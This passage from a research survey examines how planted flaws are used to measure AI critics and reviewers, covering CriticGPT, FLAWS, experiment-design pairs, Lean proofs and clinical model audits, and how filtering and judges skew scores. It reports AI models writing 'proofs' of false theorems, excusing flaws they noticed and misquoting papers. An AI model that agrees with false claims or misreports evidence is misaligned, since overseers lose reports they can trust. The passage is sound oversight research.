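Two smaller experiments used natural flaws that nobody needed to have caught during review. In one, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, another contractor looked at the answer together with the critic's comment. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without help, only 6% got a similarly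 poor rating.

So the critic found natural flaws that people had missed, but the figures don't show what share of them it found. The 24% also covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a persuasive comment can lower a contractor's opinion of an answer that was fine. Saunders and colleagues solved this problem with planted flaws.

The other experiment used automatic tests to establish independently which answers were correct. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of AI-written solutions to difficult programming competition problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Comments from an AI critic made no significant difference, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

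This is a useful but limited warning about generalising from planted bugs. The critic was an early version that wrote one review per solution, without the search over candidates. The researchers had generated many solutions to get wrong answers that were hard to tell from right ones, so these bugs were harder to catch than typical natural bugs. Still, a good result on bugs that contractors insert in ordinary code doesn't guarantee a good result on the subtlest bugs that a model makes on its own.

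### Can a model recognise an altered program?

McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to see whether the editing had left recognisable traces. Small models had trouble, and performance improved steadily with size. A small model could probably have succeeded if there were obvious traces, such as a change in formatting wherever a contractor had edited the code, so the result suggests that the contractors left few of them.

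However, this is quite a weak test of realism. A model can recognise altered code by detecting either the editing or the bug, so the success of the larger models is hard to interpret. The test also compares code that contains a planted bug with code without one, so a planted bug could pass easily and still be nothing like the bugs that ChatGPT makes. In a better test, the model would get two programs, one with a planted bug and one with a natural bug, and have to identify the planted one. Even if the model did no better than chance, people might still find one kind of bug harder to catch than the other.

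Critics can catch a bug even when a model fails to recognise the altered code. They caught about 54% of the inserted bugs in the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong.

McAleese and colleagues list among their study's main limitations that the inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from the errors language models make naturally. They suggest that models trained to insert subtle bugs might come closer to natural errors. They also point out that their code samples were short, while a real bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain. Contractors who have to describe each bug in a review comment are unlikely to plant bugs of that kind.

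### FindTheFlaws and later critics

Newer critics have done considerably better than the early ones. Recchia and colleagues tested eight AI models, the most recent from spring 2025, on five collections of questions with long worked solutions. Some of the flaws in these collections were planted, while others were mistakes that models had made by themselves. The table gives the share of flaws that the best model correctly identified, and not just the share of flawed solutions that it rejected:

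| Collection | Where the flaws came from | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Models' own mistakes, on questions selected to be hard for them | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Experts wrote the flawed solutions | 69.1% | 78.5% (AI model with the correct solution) |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | AI-written flawed solutions | 87.4% | 90.5% (AI model with the correct solution) |
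| Python650 (code) | AI-written arguments for and against a program's correctness | 76.8% | 59.6% (human expert) |
| CELS: law | AI-written solutions, with experts' notes on each sentence | 81.9% | 58.7% (human expert) |
| CELS: Lojban, a constructed language | Same as for law | 86.6% | 86.7% (human expert) |
| CELS: surgery | Same as for law | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

When the researchers asked a model to introduce a flaw, people reviewed the result, and experts sometimes improved or rewrote it. This is a reasonable division of labour, since a model can easily produce many candidate flaws and an expert can discard the ones that aren't really wrong. But rewriting a flaw also makes it more like what an expert thinks a mistake should look like.

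The flaws in the medical collection are natural, and the best model found 80.4% of them. That rate is between its results on the two collections with planted flaws in science and mathematics. It is very weak evidence about whether planted flaws are easier to find, because the subjects differ and the researchers chose the medical questions to be difficult for AI models. A fair comparison would need planted and natural flaws in the same kind of work.

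The human results also need careful interpretation. Several clinicians together set the correct answers to the medical questions, so the single clinician's 34.4% includes disagreements with colleagues as well as oversights. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a group of clinicians might have scored higher. In science and mathematics, the comparison is with OpenAI's o3 model rather than with people. The researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. In science, its description matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time, so some of the best critic's apparent misses were probably disagreements about which step went wrong first.

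With those reservations, AI critics from 2025 roughly matched or outperformed individual experts on most of these tasks. The best model was nearly perfect at judging whether Python programs were correct, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. In Kwon's more recent test of code review, the best method caught the planted defect in nearly every run, but the test included very few cases.

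Older models sometimes detected that a solution was flawed but could not explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error.

One likely reason is that a model can reject a flawed solution without reading it closely. It can solve the problem itself and infer that the solution contains a mistake if the answers differ. Most of the flaws in these collections lead to a wrong final answer, so this shortcut usually works when the model can solve the problem. It doesn't work when the problem is too hard for the overseer to solve, which is the situation that planted flaws are supposed to help with.

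The task is much harder without the shortcut, as part of the Python collection shows. For this part, Recchia and colleagues selected arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with the reasoning in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with 76.8% of all the flawed arguments in the collection. The human experts scored 26.4%, which suggests that some of the cases were ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues also examined the failures and found that both models and experts often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

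## Flaws planted by language models in research papers and experiment designs

Research papers and experiment designs rarely have a final answer that an overseer could work out independently and compare with the one given. People who can plant convincing flaws in such work are scarce and expensive. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to plant flaws, in sets ranging from 100 to 1,858.

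### From a published experiment to a flawed copy

Ebadian and colleagues made the largest of these sets. It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from 981 papers that three leading machine learning conferences chose for talks or special mention. In each pair, one design describes an experiment from the paper and the other is a copy with a flaw.

First, a language model picks a central experiment from the paper and lists the facts about it, such as the data, procedure and controls. It must mark any missing details as unspecified, and it then writes the design from the list. The list is needed because a paper often describes several similar experiments, and a model that summarised the paper directly might mix them up or invent missing details. AI checkers compare the list with the paper and the design with the list, and the researchers discard any experiment that still fails these checks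 after one repair.

Next, the model plans a flaw from the list of facts, then makes its small edit to the design. Planning the flaw first makes the edit more likely to change the method and not just the wording.

AI models then check each edit in four ways. The right-hand column gives made-up edits to the cancer analysis that would fail:

| Check | An edit that would fail |
|---|---|
| The edit really departs from the paper | Choosing 30 gene measurements instead of 20, when the paper also reports a version with 30 |
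| The edit changes the experiment someone would run | Writing "kept the 20 top-ranked measurements" for "chose the 20 best measurements" |
| A reader can find the flaw from the text alone | Adding samples from a hospital whose machine was faulty, when only the original paper mentions the fault |
| Nothing gives the edit away | Adding "without worrying about leakage" |

Claude Opus 4.6, the model that planned the flaws, also did most of the checking. None of the four checks directly tests whether the new experiment is worse than the old one, the point on which human reviewers most often rejected a pair. A final difficulty filter removes pairs that a panel of models already solves.

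The estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid comes from a human review of 210 pairs. Reviewers first chose the sounder design in each pair without knowing which was the original. They chose the original in 123 cases and the flawed copy in 73, and were unsure about the rest. The sample favoured hard pairs, so these results aren't a fair measure of human skill. After the researchers revealed the intended flaw, reviewers agreed that it was real and serious in 46 of the 73 cases where they had preferred the flawed copy. Some had presumably overlooked the flaw, but others may have deferred to the explanation, in which case 86% is too high.

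### Comparing two designs and judging one

The model under test sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 got 79.6% of the pairs it answered right, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs. Counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%.

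The order within each pair makes a surprisingly large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time, but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it must have been right in just one order for about 46% of pairs ((66 − 43) × 2). When a model is right in only one order, the original usually comes first in that order, so a test that always showed the original first would have given the models much higher scores. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this pattern.

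An overseer seldom has a sound version to compare with the flawed one, so the researchers also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher score. Every model did worse than in direct comparison, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. If its scores are no better than chance when it misses a flaw, it noticed only about 38% of the flaws, since 0.38 + 0.62 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.69.

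Even this version is easier than the overseer's job, which is to decide whether to approve the work. A model that scores the original 82 and the flawed copy 78 ranks the pair correctly, but an overseer who approves every design scoring above 70 would approve both.

### Flaws that models notice and excuse

Ebadian and colleagues also read the explanations that models gave for wrong choices. Often a model noticed the altered step but didn't count it as a flaw. One model preferred a design that leaked some information through its captions because that design disclosed the leak, while the other left the procedure unspecified. Another model objected to leaving failures out of a win rate when it read the original design first, but praised the same decision when it read the original second. Models also treated standard practice as proof of soundness, repeated the flawed design's justification, or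 claimed to remember the original paper and misquoted it.

A wrong choice in this test is therefore often a misjudgement of how much a flaw matters, whereas a baggage screener who misses a gun never sees it. The remedy may differ as well. On a set of harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when they received separate critiques of the two designs, with the objections sorted by severity. They were not told that one design contained a planted flaw. An overseer might also benefit from listing the problems before deciding which of them undermine the conclusion.

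### Finding one error in a whole paper

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a planted error in a whole paper without a sound copy to compare it with. A language model first lists the main claims of a machine learning paper. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. After filtering, the set contains 713 papers with one error each. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 448 errors and GPT-5 planted 265.

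The model under test reads the paper and returns up to ten passages that may contain an error, with the most serious first. The researchers also limit the length of each passage, so a model can't succeed by quoting the whole paper. A program then compares each passage with those affected by the planted error, by counting the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

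similarity = 1 − (word changes ÷ number of words in the longer text).

A similarity above 0.5 counts as a catch. For example, a 20-word quote from the model matches a 25-word affected passage if 12 or fewer changes separate them. An AI judge can also accept a match that the program rejected.

GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses, 19.2% within three and 9.0% with its first. DeepSeek Reasoner found 35.2% within ten guesses, and three other models found between 20% and 23%. Part of the difference comes from how many guesses the models made. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner typically returned nine passages, while the others returned four or five. When only the first three guesses count, all five models score between 12.6% and 19.2%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but the number of guesses would still affect the scores.

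The model doesn't have to explain what is wrong with a passage, so it could get credit for one that it doubts for an unrelated reason. This could happen because the planted errors undermine a paper's central claims, which any critic is likely to quote.

### Four types of error at three levels of severity

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, language models planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each preprint has one clean copy and three altered copies with four errors each, one of each type. Across the three altered copies, each type of error appears once at each level of severity:

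| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Slightly misquotes a value | Credits a paper with the wrong method | Reverses the cited conclusion |
| Numbers | Abstract and text differ in the second decimal | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | A missing factor | Units that don't match |
| General issues | A typo | Methods and results disagree | Abstract contradicts the text |

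The researchers tested twelve AI reviewing systems. Some of these were single models that received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors that three of these models found:

| Model | Short request, astrophysics | Short request, machine learning | Detailed instructions, astrophysics | Detailed instructions, machine learning |
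|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

With the same short request, the best and worst of these models differ by about 50 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro can find more errors than its score on the short request suggests. Detailed instructions more than tripled that score, and it came second, one point behind Claude Opus 5, when models scored experiment designs separately in the test by Ebadian and colleagues. A journal referee doesn't normally list typos or second-decimal mismatches, so a model that takes the short request literally will leave many of them out.

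Instructions can also change how an overseer works. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ability to run code. With the short request, it only read each astrophysics paper and replied, finding 42% of the errors in numbers. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran Python scripts to check the calculations and found 91%.

Results in one field also may not carry over to another. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics but 58% in machine learning. The researchers say this is because models know the machine learning literature better and because general knowledge of the field could expose more of the citation errors there.

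The researchers used the clean copies to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these copies were clearly false. Because this is a share of objections, it doesn't show how many sound papers drew a false alarm. Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. If those three were about different papers, 20% of the papers drew a false alarm.

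The figure also leaves out objections that were ambiguous or hedged. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general objections. The researchers checked the mathematical objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

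### Deleting what a reader needs

Litvak first planted errors in psychology papers with Claude's help, but they were too basic, and the AI models found nearly all of them. He then created harder ones by deleting text. In one paper, he removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies) requires. In another, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

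All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. A reader has to know that a missing statement should be there to notice its absence, whereas a wrong number or an exaggerated claim is visible on the page. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying text removed from a document even when they could see the original.

Deletion also has practical advantages, since it adds no new sentences that might sound odd and imitates something authors often do. But the resulting flaw may be in the report rather than the study. If a paper no longer says how the researchers calculated the outcome, the calculation may still be correct even though readers can't check it.

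An overseer could also catch many deletions by demanding more detail about everything. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public AI reviewing service complained about this habit. An AI judge classified 15% of the 283 comments they voted down as unreasonable requests for detail. A test with planted deletions therefore needs a count of such requests on papers where nothing is missing. Litvak's test doesn't include one.

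Xi and colleagues score by quotation, which wouldn't work for a simple deletion because the altered paper contains no flawed passage to quote. Tests scored this way will tend to leave out deletions, the kind of flaw that was hardest for Litvak's systems.

### Reviews that barely change

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, studied how planted flaws affect whole reviews. They argue that a reviewer weighs many things and can't mention every problem, but that serious flaws should at least make reviews more critical on average.

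They describe a paper's reasoning as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support an overall finding. A language model extracts this chain from a paper and breaks it in one of three places:

- It overstates the finding. A system that beat some earlier systems now "outperforms all existing models".
- It adds something to a conclusion that no experiment supports, such as a 7% improvement when the paper reports only 5%.
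- It weakens or reverses a result that a conclusion depends on. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807.

The model then changes the rest of the text to fit. Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables, to see how much reviews change when no flaw is planted. They compared reviews of the original and altered papers by overall score, share of positive statements, and number of soundness-related topics discussed. The planted flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

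This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. If the AI reviewers noticed a fifth of the flaws and took one point off the score each time, the average score would fall by only 0.2 points, which ordinary variation between reviews could easily hide. A reviewer who mentions the planted flaw instead of a lesser complaint may not change the review's tone. It also isn't obvious that a reviewer should think much less of a paper because a consistency score is 0.807 instead of 0.907.

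In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) later used the same set of flaws and checked whether the reviews identified them. Their system is a small model that keeps a log of the claims it still has to verify and uses what it has found so far to decide what to read next. Its reviews identified 27% of the flaws, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems they tested. These systems are newer than those in the original study, so the difference between the two findings may partly reflect real progress.

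### How the design of a test changes the score

The best scores in these tests range from 27% to 81%:

| Test | The overseer's task | Did the researchers remove easy flaws? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebadian and colleagues | Pick the sounder of two designs in both orders | Yes | 78% |
| Xi and colleagues | Quote the flawed passage within ten guesses | Yes | 39% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Review a paper with four errors | No | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
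| Litvak | Review a paper with ten errors | Replaced the first set, which was too easy | 71% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Comment on passages of a paper | Only edits that looked like typos | 72% |
| Fang and colleagues | Review a paper with broken reasoning | No | 27% |

Both the models and the tasks differ from test to test, so the table doesn't show which kinds of flaw are harder to find.

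The table doesn't show whether the rest of each paper agrees with the planted flaw. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), some of the planted errors reverse a single statement and leave related statements unchanged. One paper originally reported training and testing a model on separate data. The altered sentence describes using the same data for both, but the setup section still describes separate data. An overseer can catch this by noticing the contradiction, without understanding why testing on the training data is a problem. If the language model that planted the error had also changed the setup section, the overseer would need that understanding to catch it.

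Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted only contradictions, 1,164 of them in 257 papers. They mapped how the statements in each paper depend on each other, and found that AI reviewers missed more contradictions the further these were from the paper's main claims. People who read 50 of the altered passages rated 34% of them as not fitting the neighbouring sentences. The researchers note that a contradiction may inevitably disrupt the text around it. Still, some of these flaws may be easy to find for reasons that wouldn't apply to an author's own mistake.

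### Letting an AI judge decide what counts as a catch

Checking whether each of thousands of AI reviews names the planted flaw would take people too long, so researchers usually use another model as the judge. The judge is given the flaw, but its mistakes still affect the score.

A strict judge rejects some correct catches, which makes overseers look worse than they are. The judge used by Teo and colleagues recognised 86.8% of the correct catches in a check on their own reviewing system. With that judge, an overseer who catches 60% of the flaws would appear to catch about 52%. The judge almost never credited a catch where there was none, giving the right verdict 99.9% of the time on papers without planted flaws.

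Lenient scoring, by contrast, inflates the catch rate. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human verdicts in 253 cases where two people agreed. The totals were close, with 63 catches according to the people and 68 according to the automatic scoring, but the scoring accepted six of the 190 answers that the people considered misses. A model that found nothing might therefore still score about 3%, which matters when the true rates are as low as the 5% to 9% that models achieved with a single guess.

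The two human judges also disagreed with each other on 32 of 285 answers (11%). The comparison leaves out these answers, which are probably the hardest to score.

Using several judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used models from three companies to judge each error, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. But they may all be too generous in the same way, and the researchers compared the verdicts with a person's for only one paper. Litvak's first attempts at automatic scoring were too simplistic, and he spot-checked only a few cases of the version he finally used.

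Scores also depend on the rules that a judge follows. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, a comment counts only if it quotes the altered text and a judge agrees that it explains the same error. A reviewer who traces a strange result in a table back to a faulty equation, but quotes only the table, may get no credit. The rule also gives an advantage to systems that comment on everything. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that reports only the few problems it rates most important, found 26.5% of the errors. It also came last in Litvak's test, with 30 out of 100. Its users may prefer a short list, so a low score doesn't show that it serves them badly.

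### What removing easy flaws does to the score

Xi and colleagues report how many errors they removed at each step, which shows how much a filter for difficulty can change a test:

| Stage | Errors by GPT-5 | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Left after the model rejected invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| Left after the model rejected errors that it judged too easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
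| Left after a program removed edits that it couldn't match to the paper's text | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| Left after the model tried to find the errors itself | 632 | 1,560 |

GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 16%. The gap probably reflects a stricter standard from GPT-5 rather than subtler errors from Gemini, since the errors GPT-5 kept were harder for other models to find. The average difficulty of the final set therefore depends partly on how strictly each model filtered its own errors.

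In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 remaining errors (53%), and the researchers discarded those. GPT-5 had therefore missed every error they kept, yet it found 30.9% of them when the researchers later tested it on papers containing them. The final test was somewhat more lenient, but chance must have played a part too. If a model finds a certain error half the time, that error has a 50% chance of passing a filter that gives the model only one attempt, so such a filter keeps many errors the model can find.

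GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that survived the filter, which are about 7% of those it either kept or removed as too easy. If it would have found 90% of the easy ones (a guess, since nobody tested this), its detection rate on all of them would be 0.07 × 31% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 86%. Its score on the same papers could therefore be 31% or 86%, depending on which errors the researchers keep.

Filtering for harder items also raises the share that are faulty. In the set by Ebadian and colleagues, human reviewers accepted 93% of the pairs that three strong models had all solved, but only 66% of those that none had solved. Applying the reviewers' verdicts to the whole set suggests that about 30% of the 519 pairs solved by at most one model are invalid or debatable, compared with 7% of the others. This is expected, because a supposed flaw that isn't really one is very hard to find. So as a test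 gets harder, a larger share of an overseer's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

The mix of flaws also changes. Leaks of test data make up only 2.8% of the set, while 20.5% of the flaws are comparisons in which something else changes along with the thing being tested. Leaks may be rare in the set because Claude Opus 4.6 seldom planted them, or because the panel of models caught most of them and the filter removed them, and neither explanation depends on how often researchers leak data.

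For these reasons, a score on a filtered set isn't a detection rate for any set of naturally occurring flaws. The filter keeps flaws that a few particular models missed on particular attempts, and no author or AI agent makes errors according to that rule. Repeating the filtering with newer models would make the set harder and lower everyone's score, even if authors kept making the same mistakes.

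Filtering is still useful for comparing strong models, which might otherwise all score close to 100%. Researchers could get the benefits of both approaches by setting aside a random sample of valid flaws before filtering, and reporting each overseer's score on that sample next to its score on the hard set.

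## Flaws planted in proofs, statistical models and specifications

When a language model plants a flaw in an experiment design, someone has to judge whether the change made the design worse, and people often disagree about the hardest cases. Some flaws take much less judgement to confirm. One counterexample shows that a theorem is false, a proof checker can reject a proof, and a short calculation can show that a statistical model gives drowsy stroke patients a lower risk of death than alert ones.

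### A proof with a missing condition

Dividing both sides by *x* proves the theorem "if *x*² = 5*x* and *x* is not zero, then *x* = 5" in one step. A researcher plants a flaw by deleting "and *x* is not zero". The theorem is now false, because *x* = 0 also satisfies the equation.

Deleting the condition that *x* is nonzero can break a proof but leave the theorem true. Suppose the theorem is only that *x* is at most 5, and the proof divides by *x*. Without the condition, the proof fails when *x* is zero, but the theorem still holds because zero is at most 5. An overseer who looks for a counterexample won't find one and may approve the broken proof. The record of the flaw therefore has to state whether the theorem is false or only the proof is wrong.

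A proof checker can determine whether the proof is broken. Most of the studies below that rely on a proof checker use Lean, a language for writing proofs whose every step is checked by a small program. Lean would reject the division in both versions because that step requires *x* to be nonzero. The rejection shows only that the proof doesn't establish the theorem. In the second version, an extra line about *x* = 0 would repair the proof.

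Sometimes deleting a condition from a theorem doesn't create a flaw. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing Lean theorems and illustrates it with a function that moves a number into the interval between a lower and an upper limit. In one theorem, the result never exceeds the upper limit, provided that the lower limit isn't above the upper one. Without this condition, random testing finds a counterexample in which the lower limit is 1, the upper limit is 0 and the function returns 1. In another theorem, the result is never below the lower limit, under the same condition. The original proof of this theorem works without the condition, so the deletion, like an equivalent mutant, is not a flaw.

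Che and colleagues also altered 50 theorems by dropping a condition or changing a symbol (for example, "≤" to "<"), and asked an AI model to prove them. The model found valid proofs for six, so at least 12% of the altered theorems were still true. In most other cases it returned the file unchanged, but it may have done so because it failed to find a proof, not because it recognised that the theorem was false.

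In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted conditions on a much larger scale, producing about 575,000 altered theorems to train AI models to find counterexamples. They first removed any condition that the existing proof didn't use, but a different proof might not need the deleted condition either, in which case the altered theorem is still true. Any counterexample has to violate the deleted condition, because the original theorem covers every case that satisfies it. In the division example, the only possible counterexample is therefore *x* = 0.

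After training, the models had nine attempts at each statement in a validation sample and found counterexamples that Lean could verify for about 54% of the statements. The other 46% could be true, or false with counterexamples that were too hard to find. A researcher who kept only the confirmed 54% would have reliable labels, but only for false statements that fairly small AI models can disprove. Requiring a counterexample can therefore make a test too easy, whereas the difficulty filters used for research papers make it too hard.

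### False theorems and broken proofs

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false theorems. A language model used each problem's solution to propose a change, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined or discarded the results. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which the known solution contradicts.

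The researchers then asked ten AI models to prove the false theorems. GPT-5 did best but wrote a "proof" for 29% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70%. On the problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 wrote "proofs" for 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. This is a bad sign for overseers who review work too hard for them to do themselves. However, these are 2025 models, and a request to prove a theorem implies that it's true. An overseer whose job is to look for errors isn't given the same cue to agree.

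Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested whether models can tell a correct Lean proof from an incorrect one. They made 250 pairs, 50 in each of five categories, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right proof in both orders. Guessing would score 25%. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5, which did best overall, with CompassJudger-14B, a small model trained to compare answers:

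| What is wrong with the proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One small change, such as using the wrong assumption | 46% | 28% |
| A failed proof with comments that defend it | 52% | 34% |
| A mistake typical of AI provers | 50% | 12% |
| Long and sophisticated, but wrong | 60% | 2% |
| Python code in place of a proof | 72% | 100% |

CompassJudger's average of 35% hides a perfect score at recognising the wrong programming language and almost complete failure on long proofs.

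Lean rejects the incorrect proofs in the first four categories, so these labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. The theorems are all true, though, and Lean can reject a proof for a reason that a mathematician would consider minor, such as applying a library result in slightly the wrong form. The idea behind such a proof may still be sound.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) changed one property or relation in real proofs, such as replacing "closed interval" with "open interval". It reports that models became dramatically worse at detecting the error as the proofs got longer, but warns that the data can be noisy. Some noise is likely, because an argument about closed intervals often works for open ones too.

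### Reversed effects in clinical models

For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, including the reversed effects of drowsiness and age mentioned earlier. They reversed the effect of a risk factor in eight models, lowered the predicted risk for a group of patients in another eight, and added an abrupt jump or drop in risk to the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It couldn't see inside the models, but it could invent patients and request predictions for them. Its instructions named the three kinds of flaw but didn't mention that anyone had planted them.

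To reverse the effect of drowsiness, a program first calculates the prediction for the same patient without drowsiness. It then subtracts the effect of drowsiness where the original model added it:

altered prediction = prediction without the factor − effect of the factor.

The results for the eight reversals were:

| Reversed effect | Share of patients whose prediction changed | Average change (log-odds) | Runs that found it |
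|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96% | 1.15 | 3 of 3 |
| Leg or foot deficit (two models) | 75% | 1.53 and 1.65 | 6 of 6 |
| Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 24% | 0.63 | 3 of 3 |
| Drowsiness (two models) | 22% | 1.54 and 2.18 | 6 of 6 |
| Visuospatial disorder, a problem with perceiving space | 18% | 0.58 | 0 of 3 |
| Unconsciousness | 1% | 3.85 | 3 of 3 |

The auditor succeeded in 69 of 72 runs (96%) across all three kinds of flaw. The three runs on each model always had the same outcome, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

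The share of patients a flaw affected was a poor guide to how hard it was to find. In every run, the auditor found the flaw that changed 1% of predictions, but it never found one that changed 18%. An auditor who invents patients can try an unconscious one as easily as any other. Offutt and Hayes's semantic size, the share of inputs on which a program goes wrong, therefore probably measures difficulty better for random tests than for an overseer who can choose what to try. The size of the change seems to matter more here, although the auditor always found the reversal of atrial fibrillation, which was only slightly larger than the change it missed.

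Even with calculations this precise, the researchers had to decide how large an effect must be before reversing it counts as a flaw. They set the minimum at 0.25 after drawing a factor whose effect was so small that reversing it would have changed almost nothing. The one effect whose reversal the auditor missed averaged 0.29. A minimum of 0.3 would have excluded it, and the auditor would have caught every remaining flaw.

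Mechanical checks also helped to count false alarms, which tests with planted flaws usually measure badly. A program compared the auditor's complaints with the models' behaviour. Of the 1,089 complaints it could check, 60% failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real features that were too small to pass, but for 164 complaints (15% of the 1,089), the program couldn't find the reported feature at all. A program can confirm that predicted risk jumps slightly at a certain age, but whether the jump is a problem is a medical question.

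The planted flaw was the first complaint in 68 of the 69 successful runs on the flawed models, so someone reading only the first complaint would have done well on those models. On the unaltered models, 21 of 24 runs also listed at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six.

### Errors in a coding agent's instructions

A coding agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce a wrong result if the instructions contain an error. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (Castro, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 would notice such an error. The agent had to build a simulation of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, using a detailed guide to the physics and numerical methods.

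The researchers planted one error in each of four copies of the guide and used an unaltered copy as a control. Each error reproduced one that had come up during the project. The researchers told the agent to implement the guide exactly and log any discrepancy, but didn't tell it that the guide contained an error. A detection counted only if the log identified the error as a defect, named the affected relation, and proposed a correction.

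| Planted error | Visible symptom | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The simulation failed | Yes |
| Inconsistent units in a formula | Values about thirty times too high | Yes |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The solver's equations became singular, with no unique solution | Only after a human hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion in a porous material | Almost none | No |

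The last error made substances diffuse too quickly. When the agent fitted the simulation to experimental data, another parameter compensated for most of the error by ending up 41% lower than in every other build. The finished simulation still matched the experimental current measurements and conserved charge almost perfectly. Checking a conservation law can expose a missing term in a balance equation, but a wrong material property needn't violate any conservation law. Castro and colleagues recommend comparing the result with something outside the guide, such as an independently built simulation.

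They also report that the agent caught errors without help only when another part of the guide contradicted them. Yet they write in their description of the method that they had edited related explanatory text to prevent this kind of detection, so it is unclear how much physics the agent needed to understand to make its two unaided catches. The study had only one build for each of four errors, which makes it better evidence of how an agent can miss an error than of how often it will.

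### Added flaws and deleted evidence in policy evaluations

In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that reviews difference-in-differences studies. These studies estimate a policy's effect by comparing how outcomes changed in places that adopted it and places that didn't. The system checks each study against eleven requirements, such as evidence that both groups followed similar trends before the policy.

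The researchers wrote a short artificial study with evidence for all eleven requirements, then made 33 altered versions. They rewrote a passage to describe a flawed design in 22 of them and deleted the evidence for one requirement in each of the other 11. Using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the system detected 89% of the added flaws but only 45% of the deletions.

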